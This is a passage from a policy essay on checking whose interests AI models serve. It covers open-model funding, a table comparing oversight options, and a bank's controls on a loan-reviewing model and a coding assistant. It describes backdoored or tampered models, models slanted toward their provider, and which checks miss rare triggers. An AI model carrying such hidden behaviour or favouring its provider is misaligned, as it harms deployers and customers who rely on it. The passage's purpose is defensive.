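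The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If the government publicised only those risks, it would not warn deployers about similar faults in American models.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American AI companies the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that American releases are now too irregular for developers to plan around. It acknowledges that only a narrow range of models may be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to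 publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

European governments have funded some open models. Switzerland's federal technology institutes and national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025 and published its training data and code. The European Union helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages, which began with a budget of about 37 million euros.

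Firms content with Chinese models also have a reason to want alternatives. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. A bank that had planned to install that version on its own machines would have to keep an older one or switch to another model family.

Even an American model can favour its provider or contain an insider's tampering, so domestic origin doesn't establish whose interests a model serves. A government that funds a model could also want it to present government policies favourably.

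A public funder can demand evidence that a private provider would not volunteer. It could require the developer to publish the training data and code, save regular checkpoints and let outsiders repeat parts of the training. Making every step exactly repeatable cost Gensyn about five times as much as ordinary training, so a $10 million run would cost roughly $50 million. That may be too expensive for the largest models, but a government could more easily afford it for a mid-sized model that many banks and hospitals could run themselves.

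### Comparing the options

| Option | What it catches | What it misses | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of Chinese models | Companies that know they use one | Renamed models, hidden behaviour and all American models | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the White House and Treasury |
| AI bill of materials | Known components, and products affected by a known flaw | False entries, unrecorded training on other models' answers, hidden behaviour | Software suppliers, and their customers through prices | Voluntary G7 guidance |
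| Government testing | Weak resistance to hijacking, political slant and perhaps simple backdoors | Rare triggers and problems specific to one firm's use | Taxpayers | CAISI tests some models; a systematic programme is only a proposal |
| Independent certification | Models that fail a standard test | Anything outside the test | Providers or deployers | An option, with no loyalty certificate required by American or EU bank rules |
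| Shared testing | Infrequent failures on ordinary files | Triggers aimed at one firm | Participating firms | Firms could start now |
| Federal purchasing terms | Missing documents and some undisclosed ideological bias | Commercial favouritism and false declarations | Suppliers and taxpayers | Neutrality order from 2025; American-only clause in draft in March 2026 |
| Limits on use | Many kinds of theft and sabotage, whatever the cause | Much slanted advice | Deployers | DoorDash reports using them |
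| Public support for open models | Nothing by itself, but it gives deployers more choice | Disloyalty, unless the developer publishes enough to check | Taxpayers | Proposals in the United States; modest programmes in Europe |

A bill of materials helps the bank respond when somebody else discovers a flaw, and limits on use reduce the damage until then. The bank can begin both without a new law.

### Applying a bill of materials and limits to the bank

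The bank can write most of the loan reviewer's bill of materials itself. It would record the hashes of the weights and prompt template, the licence, the server and any files it used for further training. If it started from Qwen, it would have to enter "unknown" for most of the original training data, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the gap for a completed check.

The bank depends more on the supplier for its programming assistant. If it rented Cursor's Composer 2, the contract should require the supplier to name Kimi K2.5 as the base model and to give notice before changing it. If the supplier refused, the bank could treat the assistant as a model of unknown origin and still use it under strict limits.

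The bank would run the loan reviewer without internet access and let it read one file at a time. Software would replace names and broker numbers with codes, and the model would return a short summary and figures with page references. Running a second model on a random tenth of the files would cut the cost of resolving disagreements to about $1,000 a month. This check could reveal a widespread slant, but would probably miss a backdoor that affected only a few files.

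The programming assistant would work on a separate copy of the code, with no customer data or passwords. The bank would decide in advance which cloud services and outside software its programmers may use, so any bias in the assistant toward the provider's products would have little effect. Another programmer and an automated security scanner would check each change before the bank installed it.

A well-hidden flaw might still get past both checks, so the bank could keep its payment limits in a separate program that the assistant can't edit. That program could hold large transfers, and any unusual series of small ones, until an employee approved them. A thief who exploited the flaw would then have much less time to act and could steal much less money.
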